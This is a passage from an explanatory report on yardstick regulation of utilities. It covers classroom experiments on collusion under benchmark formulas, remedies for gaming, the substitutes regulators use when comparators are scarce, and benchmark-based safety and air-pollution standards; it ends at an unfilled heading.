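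The students adjusted their costs step by step rather than punishing each other by competing forever. A student whose cost had been lower than the other's raised it in the next round more than half the time, and a student whose cost had been higher was more likely to lower it than raise it. These adjustments were larger when the price depended only on the other firm's cost. Potters and colleagues suggest that a high cost was a clearer signal in that case because it helped only the other player. Costs fell in the last few rounds, when there was little future collusion left to protect.

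### Firms of unequal size

Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, ran a similar experiment in Groningen. The Dutch regulator, where Mulder also worked, provided funding. Their students could chat anonymously before every round, and nobody could fine them for colluding. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Students chose costs from 1 to 20, and joint earnings were highest at 12.

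The researchers first compared four benchmarks in an industry with two firms, one twice as large as the other.

| Benchmark | Predicted price if firms compete | δ needed for collusion | Average price | Rounds of full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by size | 6.67 | 1.00 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Unweighted average | 6.00 | 0.50 | 10.99 | 71% |
| The other firm's cost | 1.00 | 0.50 | 9.80 | 56% |
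| The lowest cost | 12.00 | 0 | 11.65 | 92% |

The lowest-cost benchmark led to the highest prices, as predicted. This is a problem for a regulator that would choose this benchmark to appear strict, at least if it bases the lowest-cost firm's price on that firm's own cost.

Under the weighted average, the smaller firm should have had no interest in colluding. It earns 6 points a unit whether the firms collude or compete, because the larger firm's high cost keeps the shared price well above the smaller firm's cost. Yet students colluded fully in 43% of rounds. They also competed much less than predicted. When the price depended on the other firm's cost, the price averaged 7.12 even in rounds without full collusion, compared with a prediction of 1.

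The researchers then tested two of the benchmarks in five industries. The table gives average prices, with the share of fully collusive rounds in brackets.

| Firms' market shares | Average weighted by size | Other firms' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11.00 (72%) | 10.48 (63%) |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 10.04 (58%) | 8.45 (26%) |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 9.48 (34%) | 9.06 (44%) |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 10.32 (56%) | 10.73 (74%) |
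| 2/3, 1/3 | 10.76 (43%) | 9.80 (56%) |

Across all five, prices averaged 9.71 when they depended on other firms' costs and 10.32 under the weighted average. The difference was significant only at the 10% level. Students colluded fully in 53% of rounds in both cases. Leaving a firm's own cost out of its benchmark lowered prices because students who did not fully collude chose lower costs.

The two experiments agree where they overlap, although this result seems to contradict the one from Tilburg. With two equal firms, prices in the Groningen experiment were also slightly higher under the stronger incentive, but not significantly so. Chat may explain why the gap was smaller, since students who can talk need not signal through their costs. The balance of evidence slightly favours leaving each firm out of its own benchmark when a regulator has three or more firms, or firms of unequal size, but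 not when it has two similar firms.

Differences in size lowered prices by about 1.5 among three firms but had no significant effect between two. This mattered in the Netherlands, where the regulator based network charges on a weighted average of all distributors' costs. It still uses average industry costs, according to *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation* (Pollitt, 2026). A government committee had recommended reorganising the country's uneven distributors into three to five similar companies, which would be easier to compare and supervise. In *Samenspanning bij maatstafconcurrentie* ("Collusion under yardstick competition", 2013), Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder warned that this reorganisation could raise charges, because similar firms find it easier to collude.

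The evidence on how the number of firms affects collusion is weaker. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017), in *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition*, report that adding equal firms may make collusion easier, and that the effect was stronger in the laboratory than in theory. But in their 2013 article, they found no significant difference between two and three firms, and noted that other cartel experiments find almost no collusion among more than three players. Those experiments mostly concern ordinary markets, where having more rivals makes cheating more tempting. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* found that the number of firms had no effect when the incentives to collude were held constant.

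### From students to utilities

These experiments can show that a formula changes how people behave when everything else stays the same, which no regulator could test on real companies. *Samenspanning bij maatstafconcurrentie* also points out that there is hardly any evidence that students behave differently from professionals in experiments.

The game differs from regulation in more important ways. The students knew exactly how their choices affected their earnings, and the Groningen students saw each other's true costs after every round. A utility that sees a rival's costs fall cannot tell whether the rival has stopped colluding or had a mild winter. Fifty rounds took the Tilburg students less than two hours, whereas 50 five-year price controls would take 250 years. The experimenters never changed the formula in response to suspicious behaviour, and no student risked prosecution or losing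 a career. These differences should make collusion harder for utilities, although their managers have much longer to get to know each other. The experiments therefore help to rank benchmark formulas, but they cannot show how often utilities collude.

### Making collusion unprofitable

One remedy is to offer less to firms that claim high costs. Suppose A and B both start with a unit cost of either £10 or £11, and only they know which. The regulator asks each firm to report its starting cost, requires a £2 cut and pays £100 for the effort. If both start at £10 but claim £11, they only have to cut £1 to reach £9. That effort costs each firm £25, so each keeps £75. If the regulator instead asked firms reporting £11 for a £1 cut and paid them £25, the same lie would earn each firm only £25. But firms that really had high costs would then make only half the efficient cut.

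In *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, Tangerås (2002) found that the best scheme for preventing collusion accepts more inefficiency from low-productivity firms, and less from high-productivity ones, than a scheme designed without collusion in mind. To design it, the regulator needs much more information than Shleifer's rule requires, including how likely each level of cost is, how closely the firms' costs move together and how expensive effort is.

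In his model, firms have to make their agreement before they learn their own costs and cannot communicate later. Collusion then harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. Utilities that meet regularly do not face the same limits on communication. Tangerås also found that the benefit of comparison disappears as the firms' private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. Such similarity would be ideal for the regulator if the firms did not collude, but colluding firms can agree on the same false report, so the regulator learns little more than it would from a single firm.

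Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, propose paying a firm to break ranks. In their model both firms always have the same underlying cost, so if one reports a low cost and the other a high one, the regulator knows that the high report is false. Fining the liar is not enough. If both firms lie, their reports match and nobody pays a fine, while a firm that tells the truth alone earns nothing for it. The regulator therefore has to reward the truthful firm. If R is what each firm gains when both lie, and the reward is W, collusion lasts only when

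δ ≥ (W − R) ÷ W

In the example R is £75, so a reward of £125 would stop firms with a δ below 0.4 from colluding. The regulator cannot safely offer more. A firm that really started at £11 could claim £10, reach £8 with effort that costs it £225, and collect the £100 payment plus the reward, so it would profit from lying if the reward exceeded £125. But a patient utility that values £1 in the next price control at 78p would need a reward of about £346 to stop colluding, which is far above the safe limit.

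A wider gap between high and low costs would allow a larger reward. To set the reward, the regulator has to know the size of that gap, the cost of effort and how much the firms value the future. It also has to be sure that the firms have the same underlying costs. If A has corrosive soil, both firms can report honestly and still disagree, and the regulator would reward B for having less corrosive soil.

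Chong and Huet also consider auctioning the right to serve each region. A firm that breaks the collusive agreement in the auction wins both regions, and can then exaggerate its costs until the next auction because the regulator has no other firm to compare it with. Fear of this can destabilise collusion, but only if the contracts are long and the firms are moderately patient. With five periods of regulation after each auction, their formula implies that collusion breaks down when the discount factor δ is between about 0.52 and 0.83. If the periods are five-year price controls, each contract would last 30 years.

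### Manipulation by a single firm

A firm can also mislead the regulator without help from its rivals. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, define gaming as behaviour that aims to raise profits without real gains in efficiency. Gaming is not necessarily illegal. They distinguish gaming that only makes a firm look better from gaming that changes how it runs its business.

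A firm can look more efficient without saving anything by moving costs between categories. If the regulator compares only running costs, the water company that spent £13.2 million when the regulator's equation predicted £12 million could relabel £1.2 million of repairs as investment and improve its efficiency score from 1.10 to 1.00. If that company helps to set the benchmark, the others then have to match an efficiency level that nobody has reached. Comparing total spending, as the Dutch energy regulator did, removes this particular opportunity.

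A company can also raise its allowance by increasing its cost drivers. In the same equation, each kilometre of pipe adds £10,000 a year to predicted cost, so 100 km of unnecessary pipe would add £950,000 a year to the allowance at a benchmark of 95%. If the regulator pays for the pipe separately, the company also earns a return on it. Customers pay for real waste in this case, as they do when a company postpones savings until after a review.

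Jamasb and colleagues surveyed eight electricity regulators that used benchmarking. All eight had seen firms try to influence the benchmarking method, as well as possible gaming through shifting costs or assets, for example between electricity and gas businesses. The regulators inferred firms' motives from results, and a firm may have good reasons to argue for a different model. The survey is good evidence that regulators often suspect gaming, but it does not measure how much gaming costs customers.

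### Signs in the accounts

Proven cases of utilities colluding to make a benchmark easier to meet are hard to find. Few countries use yardstick regulation, so there are few industries to study, and tacit collusion leaves no written agreement. Companies that have stopped trying to cut costs are also hard to distinguish from those with no savings left to make.

There is more evidence of manipulation by single firms. Jamasb and colleagues cite work by Di Tella and Dyck on Chilean electricity distributors, whose costs fell in the first years of each price control and rose again before the next review. Agrell and Teusch (2020) showed in *Predictability and strategic behavior under frontier regulation* that firms can manipulate a benchmark when they can predict which companies will set it. They considered mergers a plausible way to do this, and one merger in their data fits that explanation but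 does not prove it.

The Chilean pattern is the easiest to look for. A regulator can check whether costs rise in the year that will determine the next allowance and, if they do, base the allowance on an average of several years instead.

If firms collude, their costs should stay high and close together. In the Tilburg experiment, the costs of paired students differed by 1.4 on average under the formula that produced more collusion, and by 2.2 under the other formula. But Shleifer's model also predicts that the costs of competing firms will converge, so the regulator must also look at how high costs are. Similar costs are more suspicious if they stay flat while comparable work becomes cheaper in other industries or abroad.

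The regulator also has reason to question a low-cost company whose costs rise soon after it publishes the company's rivals' higher figures, especially if the company's workload has not changed. It has similar reason to question a sudden fall in costs across the industry after it announces that it will abandon the comparison, because any firms that had been colluding would no longer have a reason to keep their costs high.

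The companies may hold better evidence. Pollitt notes that regulated firms share cost data confidentially in joint benchmarking exercises, which are more accurate because no firm has a reason to distort the data. A regulator with the power to demand those figures could compare them with the regulatory accounts. A company that reports repairs as running costs to its peers but as investment to the regulator should have to explain the difference.

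## What regulators do when comparators run out

Scotland has only one water company, Scottish Water, so its regulator has no domestic firm to compare it with. According to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), the regulator uses statistical comparisons with companies in England and Wales to check that Scottish Water's costs are comparably efficient. This is an easy case for comparison across borders because the companies face similar weather, wages and drinking-water rules.

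Other regulators have to look further away for comparable firms or manage without them. They can compare the regions of one firm, calculate what a well-designed firm would spend, start from the firm's own past costs, or send staff to study the firm closely.

### Comparators from abroad

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) sets the revenue of electricity networks in most of Australia. When it reviewed the distributors of New South Wales in 2015, it had 13 Australian distributors to compare. Its consultant, Economic Insights (2014), added companies from New Zealand and Ontario and estimated cost equations from the combined group of 68.

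A larger group makes it easier to estimate the effects of cost drivers. Suppose again that unexplained differences have a standard deviation of 10% and the equation has four drivers. A regulator that judges one distributor against 12 others has a typical error of 13.4%. With 67 others, the error is 10.4%, provided the foreign companies resemble the Australian ones after the equation adjusts for the drivers.

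The AER concluded that two distributors, Ausgrid and Essential Energy, were inefficient. Before projecting their allowances from their annual operating costs, it cut those costs by 24.0% (A$118 million) for Ausgrid and 26.4% (A$110 million) for Essential Energy, according to Frontier Economics, a consultancy that advised the networks. An industry representative in Utility Magazine's *Australia's energy prices a balancing act* put the total cut for New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory at A$1.8 billion over five years. He complained that the AER had not clearly shown that the networks could absorb the cuts without harming safety, maintenance or the speed of repairs.

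Comparing a firm with foreign ones can make it look wasteful when only the accounting differs. Suppose an Australian distributor and an Ontario one each spend A$100 million on the same work, but the Ontario company records A$15 million of it as investment. Comparing their operating costs would then suggest that the Australian company should cut its spending by 15%. Frontier Economics' *Review of benchmarking* (2015) raised problems of comparability and apparent errors in the figures that networks in Ontario and New Zealand reported.

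A regulator that adds foreign firms to its sample can include a term for each country in its cost equation. These terms remove any difference that affects all of a country's firms equally, including any real gap in efficiency between the countries. The foreign firms then help the regulator estimate how costs rise with size or density, but not whether Australian distributors as a group spend too much.

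The distributors took the Australian Energy Regulator's (AER's) decisions to the Australian Competition Tribunal, which could review their merits. According to the AER, the tribunal accepted in February 2016 that the regulator could reject the companies' forecasts, but found that the regulator had relied too heavily on a single benchmarking model to produce its own. According to Conventus Law (2016), the tribunal considered the data immature, partly because many figures were estimates instead of actual costs. It also thought the consultant had used whatever data were available instead of the data most likely to give a reliable measure of efficient costs.

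The Australian Competition Tribunal told the AER to decide Ausgrid's operating costs again, using more models, comparisons with Australian businesses and a "bottom up" review of the company's forecast. The AER challenged the tribunal's rulings in the Federal Court of Australia, which dealt with five such challenges in *Australian Energy Regulator v Australian Competition Tribunal (No 2)* (2017) and a companion judgment. The law firm MinterEllison reports that the AER lost on operating costs and the cost of debt but won on a point about tax.

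The AER made its decision harder to defend by changing its method and imposing very large cuts at the same time. Energy Networks Australia's *Open Season on the Messenger?* quotes the court as observing that the AER had previously used a traditional, bottom-up form of benchmarking. A first attempt at benchmarking with new data might have survived review if the AER had used the results to decide which costs to investigate, or had phased in a smaller cut.

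The AER kept using foreign comparators after the rulings. Later in 2016, it had Economic Insights add another year of data from New Zealand and Ontario. Its benchmarking reports since then have still used data from both places, but they average the results of several models. This addresses the tribunal's complaint about relying on one model, but it would not correct any faults in the foreign accounts, which all the models use.

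### Regions of one company

Network Rail runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, so there is no similar British company to compare it with. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) instead compares Network Rail's regions and the smaller units that carry out maintenance. It looks at total spending on maintenance and the unit cost of renewing conventional track, because these are large costs that are comparable across regions.

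Comparing Network Rail's regions avoids much of the trouble the AER had with foreign accounts, because the regions use the same accounting rules and work to the same national standards. ORR's *Benchmarking Network Rail's costs* shows why the regulator needs a cost model even within one company. Maintenance spending had risen by 3% a year above inflation since 2010/11, but that could reflect more work, busier lines or higher prices. After ORR controlled for cost drivers, average regional maintenance spending in the latest year was below the model's long-term level.

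But the regions share a head office, and any waste it causes appears in all of them. Suppose five regions could each do their work for £100 million, but poor central purchasing adds £15 million to each region's costs. Local mismanagement adds another £0, £2 million, £4 million, £6 million and £8 million. If every region matched the cheapest, the company would save £20 million of the £95 million it wastes. The £75 million wasted through central purchasing does not show up in the comparison.

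*Regional Benchmarking of the British Rail Infrastructure Manager* (2016) used data from 1995/96 to 2013/14 to find the company's best-performing regions and estimate what it could save by learning from them. The period includes the Hatfield rail accident of October 2000, after which spending rose sharply across the network. Comparing regions can show which spent more than the others after Hatfield, but not whether the whole company began to spend too much. The paper also compared its results with international evidence, which can help answer that question.

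Setting one region's allowance from the other regions' costs would also give Network Rail little reason to cut costs, as with electricity networks under a common owner. If five equal regions each received the average cost of the other four, the company would lose all of any saving at the next reset. Regional managers may still compete for promotion or want to avoid embarrassment, but that depends on how Network Rail treats them.

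The company can also change the units being compared. ORR's *Cost Benchmarking of Network Rail* (2020) describes a change from ten routes to eight, and then to 14 routes under five regions. Network Rail may have had good operational reasons for each change, but each one makes it harder to follow the same unit over time. The smaller maintenance units give the regulator more observations, but they don't increase the number of independent management teams.

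### An efficient firm on paper

A regulator can also ask engineers to design a hypothetical firm to use as a comparator. Sweden's electricity regulator did this from 2003 with computer models called norm models, which represented real networks poorly. The model calculated a network that could serve a distributor's customers at their actual locations, with some spare capacity to limit power cuts. The regulator then compared the cost of this hypothetical network with the revenue the distributor had already collected.

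This method works even when there is only one firm. The firm's past waste does not enter the calculation, and firms cannot raise the standard by agreeing to keep their costs high. *Reference Models and Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks* notes that most regulators who benchmark networks have nevertheless chosen frontier methods, which use the costs of real companies.

A regulator that doesn't know what an efficient network would cost can estimate it with an engineering model, but the estimate depends on many assumptions about how to build the network. In the Swedish model, a five-metre difference in the coordinates of the connection points could change the result by €5 million. Suppose a distributor collects €60 million and the modelled cost of its network is €50 million. The distributor appears to charge 20% too much. If slightly different coordinates raise the modelled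 cost to €55 million, the apparent overcharge falls to 9%.

A real distributor has also built its network over decades, without knowing where people would live today. A model that designs the whole network at once counts the results of that uncertainty as waste. The regulator can add allowances for this, but the company then has a reason to argue over each allowance, and it knows its network better than the regulator does.

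Sweden formally abandoned its engineering model in 2009 (Wallnerström and Bertling, 2010, *Laws and regulations of Swedish power distribution systems 1996-2012*) and moved to setting revenue limits in advance. Later efficiency requirements relied on benchmarks meant to bring inefficient companies closer to efficient ones. SNS's *Analyzing prices and regulations in the Swedish electricity network market* (2022) found no statistically significant relationship between these requirements and companies' reported costs. So Sweden's difficulties with the engineering model are not evidence that ordinary benchmarking would have worked better there.

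Engineering estimates are more convincing for a single project than for a whole network. A regulator can check the estimated price of a pumping station against recent contracts for similar stations, but it has no comparable contracts for an ideal national grid, because nobody has built one.

### The firm's own past

The simplest substitute is the firm's own accounts. Last year's costs already reflect its hills, soil and customers, so the regulator needs no model to adjust for them. But basing prices on the firm's own costs brings back the ratchet effect, even if the firm reports those costs honestly.

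Suppose a company can spend £30 million on a project that will permanently save £10 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the savings are worth £200 million. The regulator resets the company's allowance to its actual costs every five years, so how much of the savings the company keeps depends on when in that period they begin.

| Year of the price control in which savings begin | Value of savings the company keeps | Gain after paying for the project |
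|---|---|---|
| 1 | £43.3 million | £13.3 million |
| 2 | £35.5 million | £5.5 million |
| 3 | £27.2 million | –£2.8 million |
| 4 | £18.6 million | –£11.4 million |
| 5 | £9.5 million | –£20.5 million |

A manager who thinks of the project at the start of year 3 will do best to wait three years, until the next price control begins. The delay costs £30 million in savings. The regulator can prevent the delay by letting the company keep each saving for five years from the date it begins. The project is then worth £13.3 million to the company, whichever year it starts.

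That change fixes the timing, but the incentive is still weak because the company keeps only about 22% of the value of its savings. It would reject the project at a cost of £50 million, even though the savings would be worth four times as much. The company would keep all of the savings if its benchmark were drawn entirely from other firms.

Forecasts based on a firm's past costs also carry forward its past waste. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Final Decision Ausgrid distribution determination* (2015) explains why the AER did not consider the actual operating costs of Ausgrid and Essential Energy appropriate starting points for their forecasts. But the AER needed the comparison that the tribunal later found inadequate to judge those costs inefficient. A firm's past costs are a good starting point only if the regulator has some other reason to believe that the firm was reasonably efficient.

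Low past spending can be just as misleading. If a water company needs £50 million a year to maintain its pipes but spends £40 million, an allowance based on its accounts will repeat the shortfall. After ten years, the company will have put off £100 million of work. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* similarly criticises Ofwat's use of historical spending, and adds that companies could count money they had not spent on renewing assets as an efficiency saving.

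A regulator needs asset records to tell a real saving from postponed work. In 2008 Ofwat ordered a full revaluation of the industry's assets, the only one since privatisation. The results implied much higher depreciation costs than Ofwat had expected. According to the Independent Water Commission, Ofwat made adjustments for some companies but found the evidence too weak for a general increase.

### Supervisors who know the company

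The Commission proposed that regulators get to know each company better. It concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on statistical comparison and taken too little account of companies' particular conditions. Some companies described a "doom loop", in which poor performers receive too little money to catch up. The Commission also objected that a benchmark set at the upper quartile treats the other three-quarters of companies as failing.

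Much of this evidence came from companies and investors, who stood to gain from a looser benchmark. In its 2024 review, Ofwat asked less efficient companies for a catch-up saving of only about 1%, which also weakens the objection to the upper quartile. The criticism that Ofwat knew too little about the condition of companies' assets has better support, because Ofwat was still seeking evidence on this in 2026.

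In 2024 Thames Water asked for more money to maintain its assets. Ofwat judged its plan inadequate and cut its allowed return, at a cost of £141 million. Thames had the worst asset health in the industry by Ofwat's measures. It may have needed the money, or it may have been asking customers to pay for its past neglect. Ofwat could not tell which by comparing Thames's spending with that of other companies, though an engineer with access to the pipes might have been able to.

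The Commission therefore recommended supervisory teams for individual companies, with engineering and financial expertise. The regulator would give their findings "broadly equal weight" with statistical models when setting prices. It would also scrap the grading of business plans that had cost Thames £141 million. The government accepted the general approach in the environment department's White Paper, *A New Vision for Water* (Defra, 2026), which proposes merging four regulators, including Ofwat, into one. Slaughter and May's *Water White Paper January 2026* (2026) quotes the White Paper's criticism that the current model "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking and economic modelling".

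Combining the statistical estimate with the supervisors' estimate can make the result more accurate. If each has a typical error of 12%, and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 8.5%. The supervisors may know about a failing treatment works that the model leaves out, and the model may show that other companies run similar works for less.

However, the supervisors' errors are unlikely to be random, because the company supplies most of their information and benefits when they overestimate its needs. If it persuades them to add £10 million that it does not need, equal weighting raises its allowance by £5 million. If they accept its actual costs as necessary, its own spending determines half of its allowance. In the earlier two-firm example, that weight halved each firm's cost reduction, from £2 a unit to £1.

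The best argument for keeping comparison, even with a small and imperfect group, is that a company cannot easily change what ten other companies spent, though it can spend months explaining its own costs to its supervisors. The Commission accepts that objective, industry-wide benchmarking is necessary to protect customers from monopoly power. It also recommends publishing how supervisors will work, checking their consistency centrally and requiring companies to be open with them.

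MPs are less confident that such safeguards will be enough. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee, tentatively supports the new regulator. The committee is particularly concerned about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It wants robust recruitment rules, audits by the department and independent analysis from regional water authorities. In a statement about the report, it also warned of a "revolving door" of staff between the regulator and the companies.

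Benchmarking companies before supervisors discuss the results with them could help. Frontier Economics' *A look at supervisory regulation* proposes that a benchmarking team first assess every company in the same way and score its risks from 1 to 5. Supervisors would then discuss the scores with the company. If the regulator also required supervisors to record the physical evidence for any change to the statistical result, a later reviewer could check whether they had evidence of a problem with the pipes or had only been told about one.

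It is unclear how the White Paper's version will work. Anglian Water, which has an interest in the answer, lists the supervisors' role in price reviews among the critical questions still open. The government needs legislation to create the new regulator, and it promised a water reform bill in 2026. It had not published one by 2 December, according to *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party that was introducing its own bill that day. The EFRA Committee wants the new framework in place by 2030. The next price review is due in 2029, so supervisors may have little time to learn about their companies before they influence what those companies can charge.

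### Choosing a substitute

A regulator should first check whether it has enough independent firms for the number of cost drivers it must adjust for (about six for one driver, at the 12.5% error used earlier). If it does, it should keep other firms' costs as the main basis for the allowance.

When a regulator has too few domestic comparators, the value of foreign firms depends on how much national differences matter. Suppose it has three comparators at home and 20 abroad, with no cost drivers to adjust for. A benchmark based on the home firms has a typical error of 11.5%, and one based on the foreign firms is more accurate only if the unknown difference between the countries is typically below about 5%. With seven firms at home and four cost drivers, the foreign benchmark is more accurate even if that difference is 20%, because seven firms are far too few to estimate the effects of four drivers.

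| What the regulator has | Main basis for the allowance | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough similar, independent firms at home | The other firms' costs | Have supervisors investigate large unexplained gaps |
| Too few firms at home, but similar ones abroad with comparable accounts | Home firms for the level of cost, foreign firms for the effects of cost drivers | Leave out each country in turn |
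| One firm with several years of reliable accounts | The firm's past costs, with each saving kept for a fixed period | Compare its regions and inspect its assets |
| One firm doing standard work, with good maps and contract prices | Engineering estimates for that work | Compare them with the cost of finished projects |
| One unusual firm with poor records | Supervisors' judgement, with part of any overspend or saving passed to customers | Have outside engineers inspect a sample of assets |

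A regulator that has to rely on supervisors' judgement can use the first price control to collect the asset records and contract prices it lacks. It should make cooperation a condition of the company's licence, because a company that benefits from its supervisors' ignorance has little reason to volunteer this information.

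## Setting safety standards from the performance of a few firms

A regulator that does not know what an efficient firm would spend often does not know how safe a firm could be either. It can address both problems by requiring each firm to match what similar firms achieve. This is a relative standard because its strictness depends on how other firms perform, whereas an absolute standard sets a fixed level of risk or performance.

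Shleifer's rule works because a firm that wastes money bears the loss itself. But much of the damage from an accident falls on people who neither own the firm nor buy from it. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would do £1 billion of damage, and its owner has only £200 million to lose. The expected damage is £10 million a year, but the owner's expected loss is only £2 million. The owner would therefore turn down a precaution costing £3 million a year, even if it eliminated the risk.

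Mistakes in the benchmark also do more harm in safety regulation than in price regulation. When the regulator overlooked firm A's corrosive soil, it set both firms' prices wrongly, but customers as a whole still paid what the service cost. If a regulator sets one plant's safety standard too low and another's too high, the second plant's extra safety doesn't protect the first plant's neighbours.

Even the safest firm may be too dangerous. Suppose three firms have a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of a serious accident each year. If the other two match the safest, the expected number of accidents falls by half. But if the public will accept a chance of no more than 0.01%, each firm's risk is still 100 times too high, and the regulator cannot discover this by comparing the firms with one another.

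### What a clean record is worth

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a firm has none is

e^(–accidents per year × years)

A firm that averages one accident every ten years has a 61% chance of going five years without one. A firm twice as dangerous has a 37% chance. If a regulator initially thought a firm was equally likely to be either kind, five years without an accident should raise its estimate of the probability that the firm is the safer kind from 50% to only 62%.

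Comparing the two firms' records directly is not much better. Over five years, there is a 47% chance that the more dangerous firm has more accidents, a 35% chance that the two tie, and an 18% chance that the safer firm has more. With a third firm that averages one accident every 20 years, ranking all three by their accident counts has only a 7% chance of giving the right order. A regulator would need about 180 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in risk between the first two firms with a one-sided statistical test at the 5% level.

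The worst accidents are rarer still. A firm with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of going five years without one, so a clean five-year record is almost no evidence that the firm is safe.

### Near misses and inspections

Regulators can learn more from frequent events. Suppose every accident comes with 100 near misses, such as a valve that fails while its backup works. The safer of the first two firms would have about 50 near misses in five years and the other about 100. That gap is four times its typical chance variation.

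Comparing two firms' safety by their reported near misses works only if near misses lead to accidents equally often at both firms and both report the same share of them. If one firm has twice as many near misses as the other but reports only half of them, while the other reports all of its own, the two firms look equally safe. A regulator that punishes high counts gives firms a reason to report less, and the firm with the best reporting system may look the most dangerous.

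Tests and inspections depend less on what firms choose to report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, sorts them into five categories by performance. In 2025, five of the 95 operating reactors were in the second category, which meant additional inspections and corrective action (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). All 95 could in principle be in the top category, whereas Medicare's ranking of hospitals always puts about a quarter of them in the penalised group.

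A regulator can also require particular practices, such as regular replacement of a seal, and check whether firms follow them. But a firm can follow every required practice and still be unsafe if the regulator chose the wrong ones.

### Nuclear operators that judge each other

American nuclear operators also evaluate one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as a form of self-regulation through peer review. The utilities helped develop INPO's performance objectives and criteria, committed to meeting them, and gave it the authority to press individual members to change.

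INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit a plant, judge its work against the criteria and give it an overall grade. INPO does not publish the grades, but the utilities' chief executives learn them, and the industry's mutual insurer has taken them into account when setting premiums. A poor grade can therefore embarrass a plant's owner and raise its premiums even if the plant has never had an accident.

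The utilities accepted this because an accident at any one of them affects them all. Each nuclear utility benefits when its peers become safer, so it has a reason to push them to improve. Firms under a cost yardstick have nearly the opposite interest, since they all gain if none of them improves. But nuclear utilities also have a reason to keep each other's failings out of the news, which makes confidential grades hard for outsiders to trust.

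INPO's contribution to plant safety is hard to measure. Plants ran more reliably in the decades after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island. INPO covers the whole industry, so there are no unevaluated American plants for comparison. Official accounts are not fully independent evidence either, since the NRC prepared its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) with INPO. Peer evaluation also supplements the law. Each utility remains responsible for running its plants safely, and the NRC is required by statute to oversee them.

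### The best five polluters

Pollution is easier to compare than accidents, because factories emit it all the time. The US Clean Air Act originally required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for toxic air pollutants based on their health effects. This worked badly because scientists were unsure which pollutants were dangerous. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to start instead from the emission levels that factories already achieved.

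Under the U.S. Code (2014), the EPA divides sources of pollution into categories, such as brick kilns, and sets limits for each. In a category with 30 or more sources, the limit for existing sources must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those the EPA has information on. In a smaller category, it must at least match the average of the best five. A new source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source. The EPA can set a stricter limit if, after considering cost and other effects, it judges that sources can meet it.

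Lawyers call the minimum strictness a "floor", although it acts as a cap on emissions. The D.C. Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court that reviews these rules, admits that the term can be confusing.

The floor becomes less demanding as the number of sources in a category falls. Suppose emissions are normally distributed across sources, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20.

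| Sources in the category | Sources that set the floor | Expected floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Best 12 | 67 |
| 29 | Best 5 | 71 |
| 8 | Best 5 | 89 |
| 5 | All 5 | 100 |

With five sources or fewer, the "best performers" are the whole industry, and the floor is simply its average.

A plant that shows it can emit less may face a tighter limit as a result. When the EPA asked the manufacturer Kohler for information, Kohler switched on a decommissioned pollution scrubber at one of its kilns, and the EPA then counted that kiln among the best performers. This is another case of the ratchet effect, and it might lead another company to leave its scrubber off. In large categories, the law reduces the effect by excluding sources that have only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate from the group of best performers.

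### Limits drawn from three test runs

Even the best plants' emissions vary from day to day, and the EPA usually knows them only from a few short tests. If it set the limit at the average of those tests, the best plants would themselves exceed it about half the time. It therefore uses an upper prediction limit, a level that it expects a future test of the same plants to stay below, typically with 99% confidence. Parker and Shrager (2014), in *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets*, explain the calculation in an EPA memo. For normally distributed data the limit is

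average + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the test runs, n is the number of runs, and m is the number of runs inspectors average when checking compliance, usually three. The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in estimating the true variation from a small sample.

Suppose the test runs average 100 units with a standard deviation of 20.

| Test runs | t | Limit |
|---|---|---|
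| 3 | 6.96 | 214 |
| 6 | 3.36 | 148 |
| 9 | 2.90 | 139 |

With unlimited data the limit would be about 127. With only three runs, the EPA allows more than twice the best performers' average emissions, mostly because it has so little data. The method protects good plants from failing by bad luck, but it also allows more pollution in the air people breathe.

Parker and Shrager recognise that t can outweigh everything else in the formula. They call for extra checks with three to six runs and rule out the method with fewer than three. The EPA can also lower the confidence level. Using 95% instead of 99% would reduce the three-run limit from 214 to 148, so this choice can affect the limit as much as doubling the data.

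One example is a category with only two furnaces, both making ferromanganese, an alloy used in steel. The EPA had six test runs and used both furnaces as the best performers, so it based the standard on the same furnaces it would regulate. The proposed limit for one group of pollutants was about twice the furnaces' average emissions, which left them a generous margin.

In another case, the furnace with the lowest average emissions would have set a limit as high as 133 micrograms per cubic metre, because its emissions varied so much. A second furnace emitted more on average, but so consistently that its limit was 72. The EPA sensibly decided that the second furnace was the better performer. With so few furnaces, this choice of how to define "best" nearly halved the limit.

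### What the courts accepted

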